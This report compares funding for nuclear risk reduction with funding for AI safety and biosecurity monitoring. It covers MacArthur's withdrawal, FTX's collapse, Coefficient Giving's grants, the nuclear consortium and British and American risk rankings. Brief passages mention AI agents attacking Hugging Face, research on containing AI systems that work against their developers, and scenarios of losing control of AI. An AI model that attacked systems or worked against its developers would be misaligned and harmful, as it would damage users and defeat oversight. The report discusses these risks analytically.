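The early part of the plan worked fairly well. Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees had contributed to the closure of a plutonium fuel facility in South Carolina, to research on running American naval submarines on less dangerous uranium, and to proposals for Japan's excess plutonium. But a proposed treaty to stop the production of weapons material never reached formal negotiations, and the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, a missile treaty with Russia and an agreement on observation flights. The evaluators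 concluded that there was no clear "line of sight" from the grants to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

The evaluators sorted the results of MacArthur's programme by whether they slowed a decline, maintained the status quo or brought a real improvement. Most of the work on treaties and diplomacy had only slowed a decline, which is disappointing for a programme meant to eliminate a whole class of material. The grants may still have been worth the money, because they helped keep American and Russian experts in contact while treaties collapsed. The evaluators measured the grants against a goal that only governments could achieve, and they said that the limited progress could reflect the difficult political environment as well as weaknesses in MacArthur's strategy.

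### The decision to leave

The evaluators said there was no clear path to a stable system by 2025 unless political conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy and grants. Their evaluation did not require MacArthur to leave the field, and it listed opportunities for further work, including support for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the disposal of surplus American and Russian material.

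At the end of 2020 MacArthur decided to stop its nuclear grants. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, three of its staff, wrote that they did not expect to achieve the programme's "ambitious goals" within its timeframe. The Arms Control Association found it "puzzling" that the foundation had not moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects. The association was about to lose a quarter of its income, but its objection is a good one, because failing to reach one very ambitious goal is little evidence that more modest ones would also fail.

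Some people in the field attribute MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear work to changes inside the foundation. A new president was reviewing its priorities, the head of its nuclear programme had left, and nobody senior remained to argue for the programme. By their account, the foundation's leaders thought climate and social justice were more relevant. This would explain why the foundation left the whole field instead of dropping one strategy, but MacArthur has not confirmed it.

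MacArthur also planned to end its other big bets eventually. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* puts their totals at $458.7 million for climate, $323.1 million for criminal justice and $139.5 million for Nigeria, compared with $130.2 million for the nuclear programme, including its closing grants. The foundation argues that it has to end programmes to "change with the times". That explains why the nuclear programme would end at some point, but not why MacArthur closed it earlier than first planned.

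### The $30 million closing programme

The MacArthur Foundation told grantees of its decision in February 2021 and promised a further $30 million over three years. It chose the last grants in June 2022 and scheduled the final payments for the end of 2023, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Most of the money went to four aims, and evaluators later rated progress toward them as none, some, mixed or good. The figures come from the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

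| Aim | Grants, $ million | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support core organisations | 12.8 | 10 | Good |
| Bring new people into the field | 5.5 | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | 4.3 | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | 3.1 | 5 | Some |

Grantees were less secure than the "good" rating for supporting core organisations suggests. Nearly half of the ten had found some replacement money, but most still worried about whether they could keep working as before, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. The rating also took into account whether grantees stayed on good terms with MacArthur, which would not replace their lost funding.

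A more basic problem with the recruitment effort was that MacArthur was encouraging new people to enter the field just as the foundation itself was leaving. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. In 2022, Toma had predicted a "potentially irreversible" loss of experts. The final evaluation does not give the number who left. It describes the timing of MacArthur's exit as "sensitive" because nuclear risks were rising.

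### The uncertain yearly totals

Data on nuclear philanthropy usually come from the Peace and Security Funding Index, which the Peace and Security Funders Group compiles with Candid, a non-profit that collects data on grants. The index's online database gives much higher totals for 2017 and 2018 than the index originally showed. The database totals below come from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. The original figures come from the *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) and, for 2018, from Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has funded nuclear work since the early 1980s.

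| $ million | Database total | Earlier index figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 | – |
| 2017 | 72.9 | 48.1 |
| 2018 | 83.7 | 37 |
| 2019 | 49.8 | – |
| 2020 | 33.5 | – |
| 2021 | 27.2 | – |

Funding in the database fell by 68% between 2018 and 2021, but the index shows only a modest decline over that period. From 2017 to 2018, the database total rose by 15%, while the index figure fell by 23%.

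A few very large grants can produce a peak like the one in 2018. The biggest entry under nuclear issues in the database came from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a former US government agency that financed American investment abroad. An entry like this can raise the total by millions without giving any think tank more money, and it isn't private philanthropy. Funding also appears to jump and then fall if a foundation awards $30 million over three years and the database counts it all in the first, although the grantees get $10 million each year.

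Classification is another problem because the index can count the same grant under several headings. A project on nuclear weapons and climate change, for example, might appear in full under both. The three main categories for 2017 add up to $548.5 million, but foundations gave only $435.4 million in all. Reclassifying a grant can also change the nuclear total even if the foundation gives the same amount.

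Late reports may also explain some of the revisions. The 2017 figure grew by half after it was first published, and the 2021 total dates from about a year after the grants, so it may have grown since too. The safest reading is that nuclear philanthropy was falling by 2020 and that measuring from the 2018 peak overstates the decline. The decline began before MacArthur announced its exit, so the exit cannot explain all of it.

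No comparable series covers the years since 2021. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (2024) that MacArthur's withdrawal had reduced the total from $50 million to $30 million a year. He was appealing for donors, but his numbers are close to Toma's and to the database's for 2020 and 2021.

### The replacement that never came

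In June 2022 the gap looked manageable. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was starting a nuclear programme and expected to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore calculated:

MacArthur's average giving − Longview's planned giving = $15 million − $10 million = $5 million a year

She expected this gap to open only after 2023, because the closing programme would pay out about $10 million a year until then. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie, and later Matthew Gentzel, a specialist in emerging technology.

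The $10 million was to come from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Both FTX and the fund collapsed in November 2022. Longview had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear work in 2023, 5% of what it had planned. Replacing the $10 million with $500,000 increases Toma's yearly gap from $5 million to $14.5 million.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious funder to replace MacArthur. It was the largest funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good, and several people who worried about MacArthur's exit belonged to that movement. According to Todd, Open Philanthropy instead raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, he wrote that the movement's funding had become even more concentrated in Open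 Philanthropy after FTX failed, and that almost none of it went to nuclear security.

Todd suggested that smaller donors give Robichaud and Gentzel about $3 million a year to support the best of the projects MacArthur had dropped, though he did not think Open Philanthropy was obviously making a mistake. Either way, nuclear groups had lost two possible replacements for MacArthur within about two years, one through bankruptcy and the other by its own choice.

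### Founders Pledge and the nuclear consortium

Founders Pledge, a network of entrepreneurs who promise to donate part of their wealth, took a smaller role. It arranged Toma's study to find out whether MacArthur's exit endangered any important work. If not, it reasoned, donors could spend the money on something else.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists two nuclear grants from 2023 and 2024 that its staff recommended and outside donors funded. The larger, $2.5 million, went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, for the "Averting Armageddon" project. The other, $200,000, went to the Pacific Forum for talks between American and Chinese experts. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave the Pacific Forum another $250,000 for talks that also include Russia.

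In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York brought Founders Pledge, Longview and other donors together in a consortium with up to $10.2 million. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of this over two years, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). Persbo and Seyle explain in *Reclaiming Relevance* (2025) that members review applications together but choose separately which projects to fund. This saves effort and lets one donor match another's money. Both work for PAX sapiens, a consortium member, and admit that philanthropy alone cannot revive the field.

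The consortium made its first awards in January 2026, giving $5.44 million to 12 projects chosen from nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Two are closely related to monitoring. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study how to verify compliance with the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre received $473,500 to assess China's nuclear programme from public information. Together they account for about a fifth of the money. Most of the rest is for research on crises and deterrence or for talks.

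Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, of which the consortium funded about 8%. Longview is looking for donors, so it has a reason to describe the unfunded proposals favourably. But even if only a quarter of the proposals were good, the consortium would have needed three times as much money.

Carnegie also makes its own nuclear grants. It awarded $3.2 million in October 2025 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2025) and announced $8.2 million in grants on the same day that the consortium's first awards were announced (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2026). Carnegie helped to pay for eight of the 12 consortium projects, so the $8.2 million may include some of the money in the consortium's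 awards. The three announcements therefore represent between $12.6 million and $16.8 million in new grants over four months. This is not a yearly total, because some of the grants will be spent over several years and other funders, such as the Ploughshares Fund, are not included.

The consortium's second call closed on 29 May 2026. It offers grants of $50,000 to $1 million for work on three subjects, one of which is verification and monitoring. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) says decisions are likely in late autumn or winter.

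### A billion dollars for AI safety

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, partly because it was attracting more donors. The table shows its commitments on AI and biological risks, as reported in its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security, including training and recruitment | 168 | 351 | More than 1,000 expected |
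| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | More than 150 by about the end of August |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than it committed in all of 2025. This is also more than the $313 million that the database records for all nuclear philanthropy from 2016 to 2021. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments so far in 2026 are more than 130 times the Biological Weapons Convention's 2017 budget.

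These figures are commitments rather than yearly spending, so large grants distort them, as they do the nuclear figures. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Carnegie's nuclear programme awarded about as much between 1983 and April 2025, without adjusting for inflation. If Coefficient Giving makes fewer grants of this size in 2027, its total could fall sharply while the organisations it supports keep growing.

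The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives two main reasons for the increase. Many experts now expect AI that could transform society to arrive sooner than they had thought, and new organisations need time to hire and plan before larger donations arrive. The staff have also simplified approval, so a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. They approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

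Nuclear and AI groups face different limits. Coefficient Giving says a staff shortage is the main limit on its work, while the nuclear consortium has far more applicants than it can fund. A nuclear researcher may wait six months or more for a decision on a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars.

The comparison is limited because neither total measures spending on monitoring. Much of the AI money pays for basic research or for training new specialists. The biosecurity total covers the whole field, and DNA screening and outbreak detection are only parts of it.

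### Independent AI evaluators

Some of Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants pay for AI monitoring. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and tests what models can do, is to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four. It is roughly tripling its capacity. Redwood Research, which mainly studies how to detect and contain AI systems that work against their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Its chief scientist also helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

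Spread evenly, these grants come to about $23 million a year for Epoch AI and at least $35 million for Redwood, together nearly six times CAISI's yearly appropriation. The three organizations do different work, but the figures show how much American monitoring of AI now depends on private donors. Neither non-profit has legal power to demand access to a company's models.

Donations allow an evaluator to work without payment from the companies it assesses, but they can make it dependent on a single funder, as the Arms Control Association partly was on MacArthur. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. About four fifths of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and just over $200 million came from other donors. If the couple changed their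 priorities, AI safety groups could lose far more money than nuclear groups lost when MacArthur left.

More donors would reduce this risk, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects the AI boom to produce them. Some would presumably own shares in AI companies. Their money could still pay for honest testing, but evaluators would need to be able to publish unfavorable results about companies their donors partly own.

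### Who chose AI or biology over nuclear work

Open Philanthropy is the clearest case of a funder that preferred AI and biology. It knew about the nuclear field's needs because GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which it grew, had reviewed them in *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015). GiveWell saw the largest gaps in work outside the United States and in advocacy within it. But Open Philanthropy had no large nuclear programme to close when it chose its priorities, so nuclear groups lost a possible donor rather than existing grants. Its growth since then has not obviously reduced funding for other causes either, because it is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals in 2026.

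The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation comes closer to a switch from nuclear weapons to a newer technology, though that technology was cybersecurity rather than AI or biology. It began a $25 million nuclear security programme in 2008. As the programme wound down, the foundation started a cybersecurity initiative and soon committed twice as much to it, according to *War and Peace Hall of Fame*, a ranking of peace funders. The sequence suggests that Hewlett's interests changed, but it does not prove that the foundation closed one programme to pay for the other.

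Many foundations stopped funding international security work long before AI became a serious competitor for their money. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 foundations that made grants in the field in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Ford and W. Alton Jones, two prominent funders, left in the 2000s. Some donors thought that arms control had stalled, and attention was moving to terrorism and civil wars. Others doubted that private grants had done much to end the Cold War. MacArthur later raised a similar concern when it said it could not see a path to its goals.

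The Future Fund's collapse left less money for AI safety and other causes that effective altruists support, as well as for nuclear work, and was unrelated to any preference for AI. AI safety still had Open Philanthropy, while nuclear work had no remaining funder of that size.

MacArthur later took up AI, so its exit from nuclear funding looks like a switch. In October 2025 it joined nine other foundations in Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, two to three times the usual estimates for nuclear philanthropy. MacArthur has also made AI a new big bet, according to its *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. It announced a further $10 million of its own in *$10 Million to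 Advance AI By and For People*.

MacArthur's priorities have changed, but there is no sign that it gave up nuclear grants to pay for AI. Nearly five years passed between its decision to leave nuclear work and the launch of Humanity AI, and MacArthur's staff did not mention AI when they explained the decision. Humanity AI also covers the arts, jobs, democracy and education as well as security, so its scope is broader than the risks that monitoring bodies deal with.

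AI is also becoming a larger part of nuclear philanthropy. In October 2025, Carnegie gave $3.2 million for research on how new technologies affect nuclear risks. Longview focuses particularly on the use of AI in targeting and in nuclear decisions, and in October 2026 Founders Pledge gave $100,000 for international talks on AI and nuclear weapons. All of this counts as nuclear funding, and the two risks are connected. But unless total nuclear funding grows, spending on AI leaves less for older tasks such as improving treaty verification.

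## How risks are ranked and how the money should be divided

Some foundations explicitly compare causes before choosing where to give. Governments also rank risks, in national risk registers and intelligence assessments, but mainly to plan for emergencies and inform legislators. These rankings have little visible effect on how much money monitoring bodies receive. They would also be a poor basis for dividing money, because extra money does not always do the most good when spent on the largest risk.

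### Britain's grid of likelihood and impact

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment. The July 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score most of them from 1 to 5 on both likelihood and impact, and plot them on a grid.

They start with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, this is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. The responsible department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. To estimate the chance of an attack, officials weigh the attackers'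 intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

For impact, officials rate the harm on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the ratings into one score. Expert panels challenge the results. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these thresholds:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
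| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each additional point for likelihood or impact represents a roughly fivefold increase in probability or deaths. A 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 2% chance of 500 deaths both come to 10 expected deaths, so a risk that scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact has about the same expected deaths as one with the scores reversed.

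The next table shows where the 2026 grid puts nuclear and biological risks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 5–25% |
| Larger CBRN attack | 5 | Probably below 0.2% |
| Medium-scale CBRN attack | 4 | 1–5% |
| Smaller CBRN attack | 2 | 5–25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving Britain or its allies | 4 | 1–5% |

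The likelihood of the largest CBRN attacks is inferred from their place on the grid, beside civil nuclear accidents. In the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, "nuclear miscalculation" means that a state misreads another's intentions and responds with a nuclear strike. Its likelihood appears to have dropped one band since the 2025 edition.

This grid is of limited use in choosing between nuclear and biological monitoring. Officials group the most sensitive risks and publish only their average, so chemical, biological and nuclear attacks share the same three entries. They also score mainly the harm to Britain, even when the event happens abroad. A nuclear war between two distant countries could kill millions and still receive a score of 4.

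The top impact score has no upper limit, so it hides the differences that matter most for catastrophic risks. A disaster that kills 1,500 people in Britain and one that kills 300,000 can both score 5, although at equal likelihood the second has 200 times the expected deaths. Assessing attacks over two years and pandemics over five also distorts comparisons. If the yearly risk stays the same, a 4% chance of an attack within two years is equivalent to about a 10% chance within five, which would put the attack in a higher likelihood band.

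AI has no position on the grid. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that does harm gradually, rather than an event that needs an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, including the growth of engineering biology and the use and capability of AI. Departments have to consider how these risks affect the events on the grid. For instance, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 register has new entries for cyberattacks on data centres and water systems, both with a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact of 3, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

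In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all risks under review and pointed to the chronic-risk analysis and the science department's separate AI risk register, according to Parallel Parliament. Treating AI's effects on jobs or public trust as chronic makes sense, but it is less convincing to treat break-ins to computer systems by AI agents that way, because a break-in is a sudden event that officials could describe and score like any other attack.

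### The American threat assessment

American intelligence agencies rank threats in words instead of scores. In its March 2026 annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) names its top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. That list does not include AI, which the agencies discuss mainly as a contest with China for technological leadership, though they add that humans must keep control of the machines.

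Advocates of nuclear and biological monitoring can cite several points in the assessment. The agencies expect the number of missiles that threaten the United States to rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, although this includes missiles with conventional warheads. They warn that countries without weapons of mass destruction may seek them if they doubt their allies or no longer expect serious penalties. They also say advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats, and that technologies with both civilian and military uses make weapons programmes harder to detect.

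The agencies concentrate on the coming year, which gives more weight to harm that is already happening. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the year to September 2025. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be far worse but is unlikely in any single year, so an annual assessment can easily understate the risk.

### Rankings without budgets

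The UK government seems to have no published rule for converting risk scores into amounts of funding. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) aims to assess the country's resilience in order to target "interventions and resources", but each department is responsible for planning for its own risks. Ministers do use the rankings to argue for spending. They note in the foreword to the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) that biological risks "regularly top the National Risk Register" and call for investment now.

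Budgets often don't follow risk rankings. Britain promised its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, although AI has no risk score. In the United States, weapons of mass destruction are among the intelligence agencies' top concerns, yet the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the core nuclear non-proliferation programmes by 10%.

There are good reasons not to tie budgets tightly to scores. Planners use the British register to prepare for emergencies, so a high score for a pandemic may be a reason to stockpile medicine rather than to monitor laboratories. A low score can also result from monitoring that works, and cutting the inspectors could then raise the risk. The scores are also too coarse to set budgets. If funding for nuclear diplomacy had followed the apparent change in the score for nuclear miscalculation, it might have fallen by about four fifths in a year.

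### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many donors, especially those influenced by effective altruism, use a framework that takes account of what others already spend. Scale is the amount of harm a problem causes or could cause. Neglectedness is how little money and effort goes into reducing it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem extra resources would remove. For a risk measured in deaths, the three combine as follows:

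deaths prevented per extra $1 million = (expected deaths × share prevented by 1% more spending) ÷ cost of 1% more spending, in $ million

The invented figures below compare a larger risk with a smaller one that gets much less money. In the last column, the smaller risk is harder to reduce.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk | Smaller risk, harder to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
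| Yearly spending, $ million | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of 1% more spending, $ million | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of deaths this prevents | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Deaths this prevents | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |
| **Deaths prevented per extra $1 million** | **1** | **4** | **0.8** |

One risk kills five times as many people as another, but the next $1 million would prevent four times as many deaths if spent on the smaller risk. If extra spending on the smaller risk were only a fifth as effective, the larger risk would be the better choice.

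Even in the first case, a funder should not give everything to the smaller risk, because each extra million spent on a risk prevents fewer deaths than the last. If the two risks are equally tractable, the best way to divide the $1,050 million is in proportion to expected deaths, which is five to one. The larger risk would then get $875 million and the smaller $175 million, so $125 million should move from the larger to the smaller.

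Real comparisons are much less certain because people disagree about every input. In *Nuclear weapons*, the charity 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50%, but the chance that one would end humanity or permanently ruin its future at about 0.01%. It therefore recommends work on nuclear risk but ranks it below its highest priorities. A donor who cares mainly about preventing human extinction will weigh these figures differently from one who cares about deaths in the next few decades. The charity cites a survey of researchers that implies a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, which means at least 3,900 expected deaths a year.

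The number of people a nuclear war would kill depends heavily on whether it causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes famine. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 warheads and found the world would cool by about 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. A team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, studied the same war and found cooling of at most 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. 80,000 Hours thinks each group has made reasonable criticisms of the other, but notes that both may be biased, because the first believes fear of nuclear winter keeps the world safe and the second works for the government that owns the weapons.

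### What counts as spending on nuclear risk

Estimates of how neglected nuclear risk is vary just as widely. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear war*, an older profile, put spending at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and judged the issue "not as neglected as most other issues we prioritise". The newer profile puts spending at about $1 billion a year, including about $30 million from philanthropy, and concludes that there are probably good opportunities that others have neglected.

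Both estimates are "quality-adjusted", meaning the charity discounts money it thinks does little to prevent the worst wars. For the older estimate, it reduced a total of perhaps $10 billion or more because much of the spending protects only one country, gives one country an advantage over another, or addresses the spread of weapons rather than war between countries with large arsenals. The discount in the newer profile must be steep, because the US non-proliferation account alone gets more than twice the profile's $1 billion estimate.

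Christian Ruhl, who works on nuclear risks at Founders Pledge, thinks the older range was misleading. He suspects it included reactor safety, the security of nuclear material and even some maintenance of nuclear weapons. He compares this to adding together spending on AI ethics and on making AI more capable, then concluding that AI safety has plenty of money. He would instead add up the budgets of the diplomatic and defence offices that work directly on the problem, which he expects would give a much smaller total.

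There is also a good case for the broader count. A bomb needs nuclear material, so guarding that material reduces the risk of an attack, and each new nuclear-armed state creates new ways for a war to start. On that count, philanthropy is a very small part of the total. Losing all of the $47 million a year that foundations gave before MacArthur left would reduce total spending by 4.7% if the total is $1 billion and by 0.5% if it is $10 billion.

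Which risk deserves the next dollar can depend on which spending is counted. In the invented example, suppose that only $200 million of the $1,000 million spent on the larger risk really addresses it. A 1% increase then costs $2 million instead of $10 million and still prevents 10 deaths, so each extra $1 million prevents 5 deaths instead of 1. That puts the larger risk ahead of the smaller one, where each extra $1 million prevents 4.

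A consistent comparison has to use the same boundaries for harm and spending. An analyst who leaves out spending on securing uranium should also leave out expected deaths from terrorism with stolen uranium. The right boundary also depends on who is deciding what to fund. For a foundation that pays for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, the relevant total is what others spend on such talks, probably a few million dollars a year. For a government considering the IAEA's budget, it is what the world spends on safeguards. Within the US non-proliferation account alone, the total for 2026 ranges from about $710 million to $2,367 million, depending on which programmes are included.

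A discussion of *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, a Founders Pledge study of how to limit a nuclear war once it has begun, raised the further question of whether to judge neglectedness by past or expected future spending. The choice makes a large difference for AI because Coefficient Giving expects its AI safety commitments in 2026 to be about six times those of 2024. A donor who relied on the 2024 figure would greatly overestimate how neglected the field is now.

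### The case for shifting towards AI and biotechnology

One argument for spending more on the newer risks is how fast the technology is changing. In an April 2025 test, an AI system outperformed 94% of virologists with doctorates, according to NTI, and models have improved a great deal since. The result suggests that expert knowledge is becoming less of a barrier, although answering questions well is different from growing a virus in a laboratory. NTI also argues that governments designed nuclear and biological controls for a world with fewer dangerous actors and slower change.

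The public bodies that deal with AI and biotechnology risks are small. CAISI gets about $10 million a year and the biological weapons treaty office has four regular posts, while the IAEA spends €171 million a year on verification. If each extra million achieves less as spending grows, as in the example, a small increase should help these bodies a lot. Neither field has an international inspectorate, and the methods inspectors would need, such as ways to check how data centres use their chips, are at an early stage. Developing them now would save time if governments later agree to inspections.

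The best reply is that these bodies are often limited more by access, legal powers or staff than by money. The British AI institute lost access to a new model in 2026 although its budget was several times CAISI's, and doubling the biological weapons office's budget would not give it the right to inspect laboratories. Coefficient Giving says its own AI work is short of people more than money. When experts are scarce, another $10 million may mostly raise their salaries or move them between organisations.

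This reply is stronger for philanthropy than for governments, because private AI groups now have one very large donor, while CAISI still has too little money to compete for staff. Training people takes years, so supporters of the shift can also argue that waiting until there are enough experts would guarantee a shortage. But the long training time is a reason to increase budgets steadily and pay for training early, rather than to move a large sum at once.

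### The case for protecting nuclear work

The argument for nuclear work starts with the arsenals. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in 1986, but the total is falling only because countries are dismantling retired ones. The number not yet retired has risen since about 2017, according to 80,000 Hours. China had an estimated 500 warheads in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020, and American defence analysts think it could have 1,500 by 2035. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed warheads, reached its expiry date in February 2026 and had no provision for a further extension. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that the risk of proliferation grows as global agreements and enforcement weaken.

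Growing arsenals are a better argument for diplomacy and arms-control research than for a larger IAEA budget, because IAEA safeguards do not count or limit Chinese or Russian warheads. The stronger argument for safeguards is that other countries might build a first bomb. Officials in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, South Korea, Japan and several other places have expressed interest in nuclear weapons in recent years. If these countries become less confident in American protection, one of them may go further, and inspectors may be the first to notice.

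Nuclear inspection also has a long record and works well where inspectors have access, whereas evaluators of AI models still disagree about how to test an agent. Spending on a proven method has a more predictable return. Inspectors can lose access, as they did in Iran, where years of expertise were then of little use. This is the usual objection to nuclear inspection, but it also applies to every proposed AI or biological inspectorate, and the IAEA at least has records from before June 2025 to compare with what it finds.

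Expertise is slow to rebuild, so cutting a budget and restoring it later can cost more than keeping it. Suppose a laboratory saves $5 million a year for two years by disbanding a team that can verify warheads, then needs $15 million to recruit and train a new one. It has lost a net $5 million and gone two years without the team. Supporters of newer work can fairly reply that any programme could use this argument to protect its budget forever. The argument should therefore carry more weight for skills that no one else has, such as measuring plutonium in a foreign plant, than for general policy research.

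Ruhl argues that a field can rank below others and still be badly short of money. He does not claim that nuclear security should get more money than biosecurity or the risks of transformative technologies. Around the time MacArthur made its last payments, he estimated nuclear philanthropy at $30 million to $40 million a year, less than half the $100 million budget of the film *Oppenheimer* and small enough that a single wealthy donor could have doubled it.

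This argument is persuasive, and the worked example supports it, because the best division gave money to both risks. A donor with only a few million dollars can still object that all the money should go to the best option, since such a small sum would hardly change how much good the next dollar does. But Coefficient Giving is no longer in that position. Its next grant for AI safety probably achieves less than its first ones did, and spending a few million dollars on the best nuclear projects would hardly affect its AI work.

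### How far the choices compete

Governments face less of a trade-off than the argument between the two sides suggests, partly because most of the money comes through separate appropriations bills and treaty dues. The sums are also small. It would cost roughly $75 million in all, at $1.15 to the euro, to pay the American arrears to the OPCW (about €14 million), restore the IAEA's price adjustment for 2027 (€34 million), raise CAISI's funding to the president's request ($18 million) and add three posts to the biological weapons office (at most $750,000). That is about 1% of the increase the administration requested for American nuclear weapons in 2027, and other countries would pay most of the IAEA's share.

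Competition for experts may be more serious than competition for money. The US nuclear counterterrorism programme wants to retain nuclear experts to test AI models, which would leave them less time for export controls or emergency planning. AI companies can also pay far more than an inspectorate. Some specialists would be useful in both nuclear and AI work, particularly those who know how to check a secretive organisation's claims without learning its secrets, so funding their training would help both.

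Work on AI can directly reduce nuclear and biological risks. A tester paid from an AI budget reduces biological risk by finding that a model helps users make a pathogen and persuading the developer to fix it. NTI notes that 41 of the 46 weapons and related systems examined in the American nuclear modernisation plan will get new or upgraded digital components, which AI-assisted hackers might attack. Nuclear security work can also reduce risks from AI, because guards on a stock of highly enriched uranium protect it from thieves, including any who use AI to plan the theft. A donor who counts only the effect on one risk will undervalue such projects.

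A foundation with a fixed yearly budget faces a real trade-off, as does a government department choosing between two of its own programmes. For a government, a sensible order is to pay the treaty dues it owes, then keep the specialist teams that would take longest to replace, then divide the rest according to how much an extra million would achieve in each area. It would have to repeat the last step every year or two because the figures, especially those for AI, go out of date quickly.
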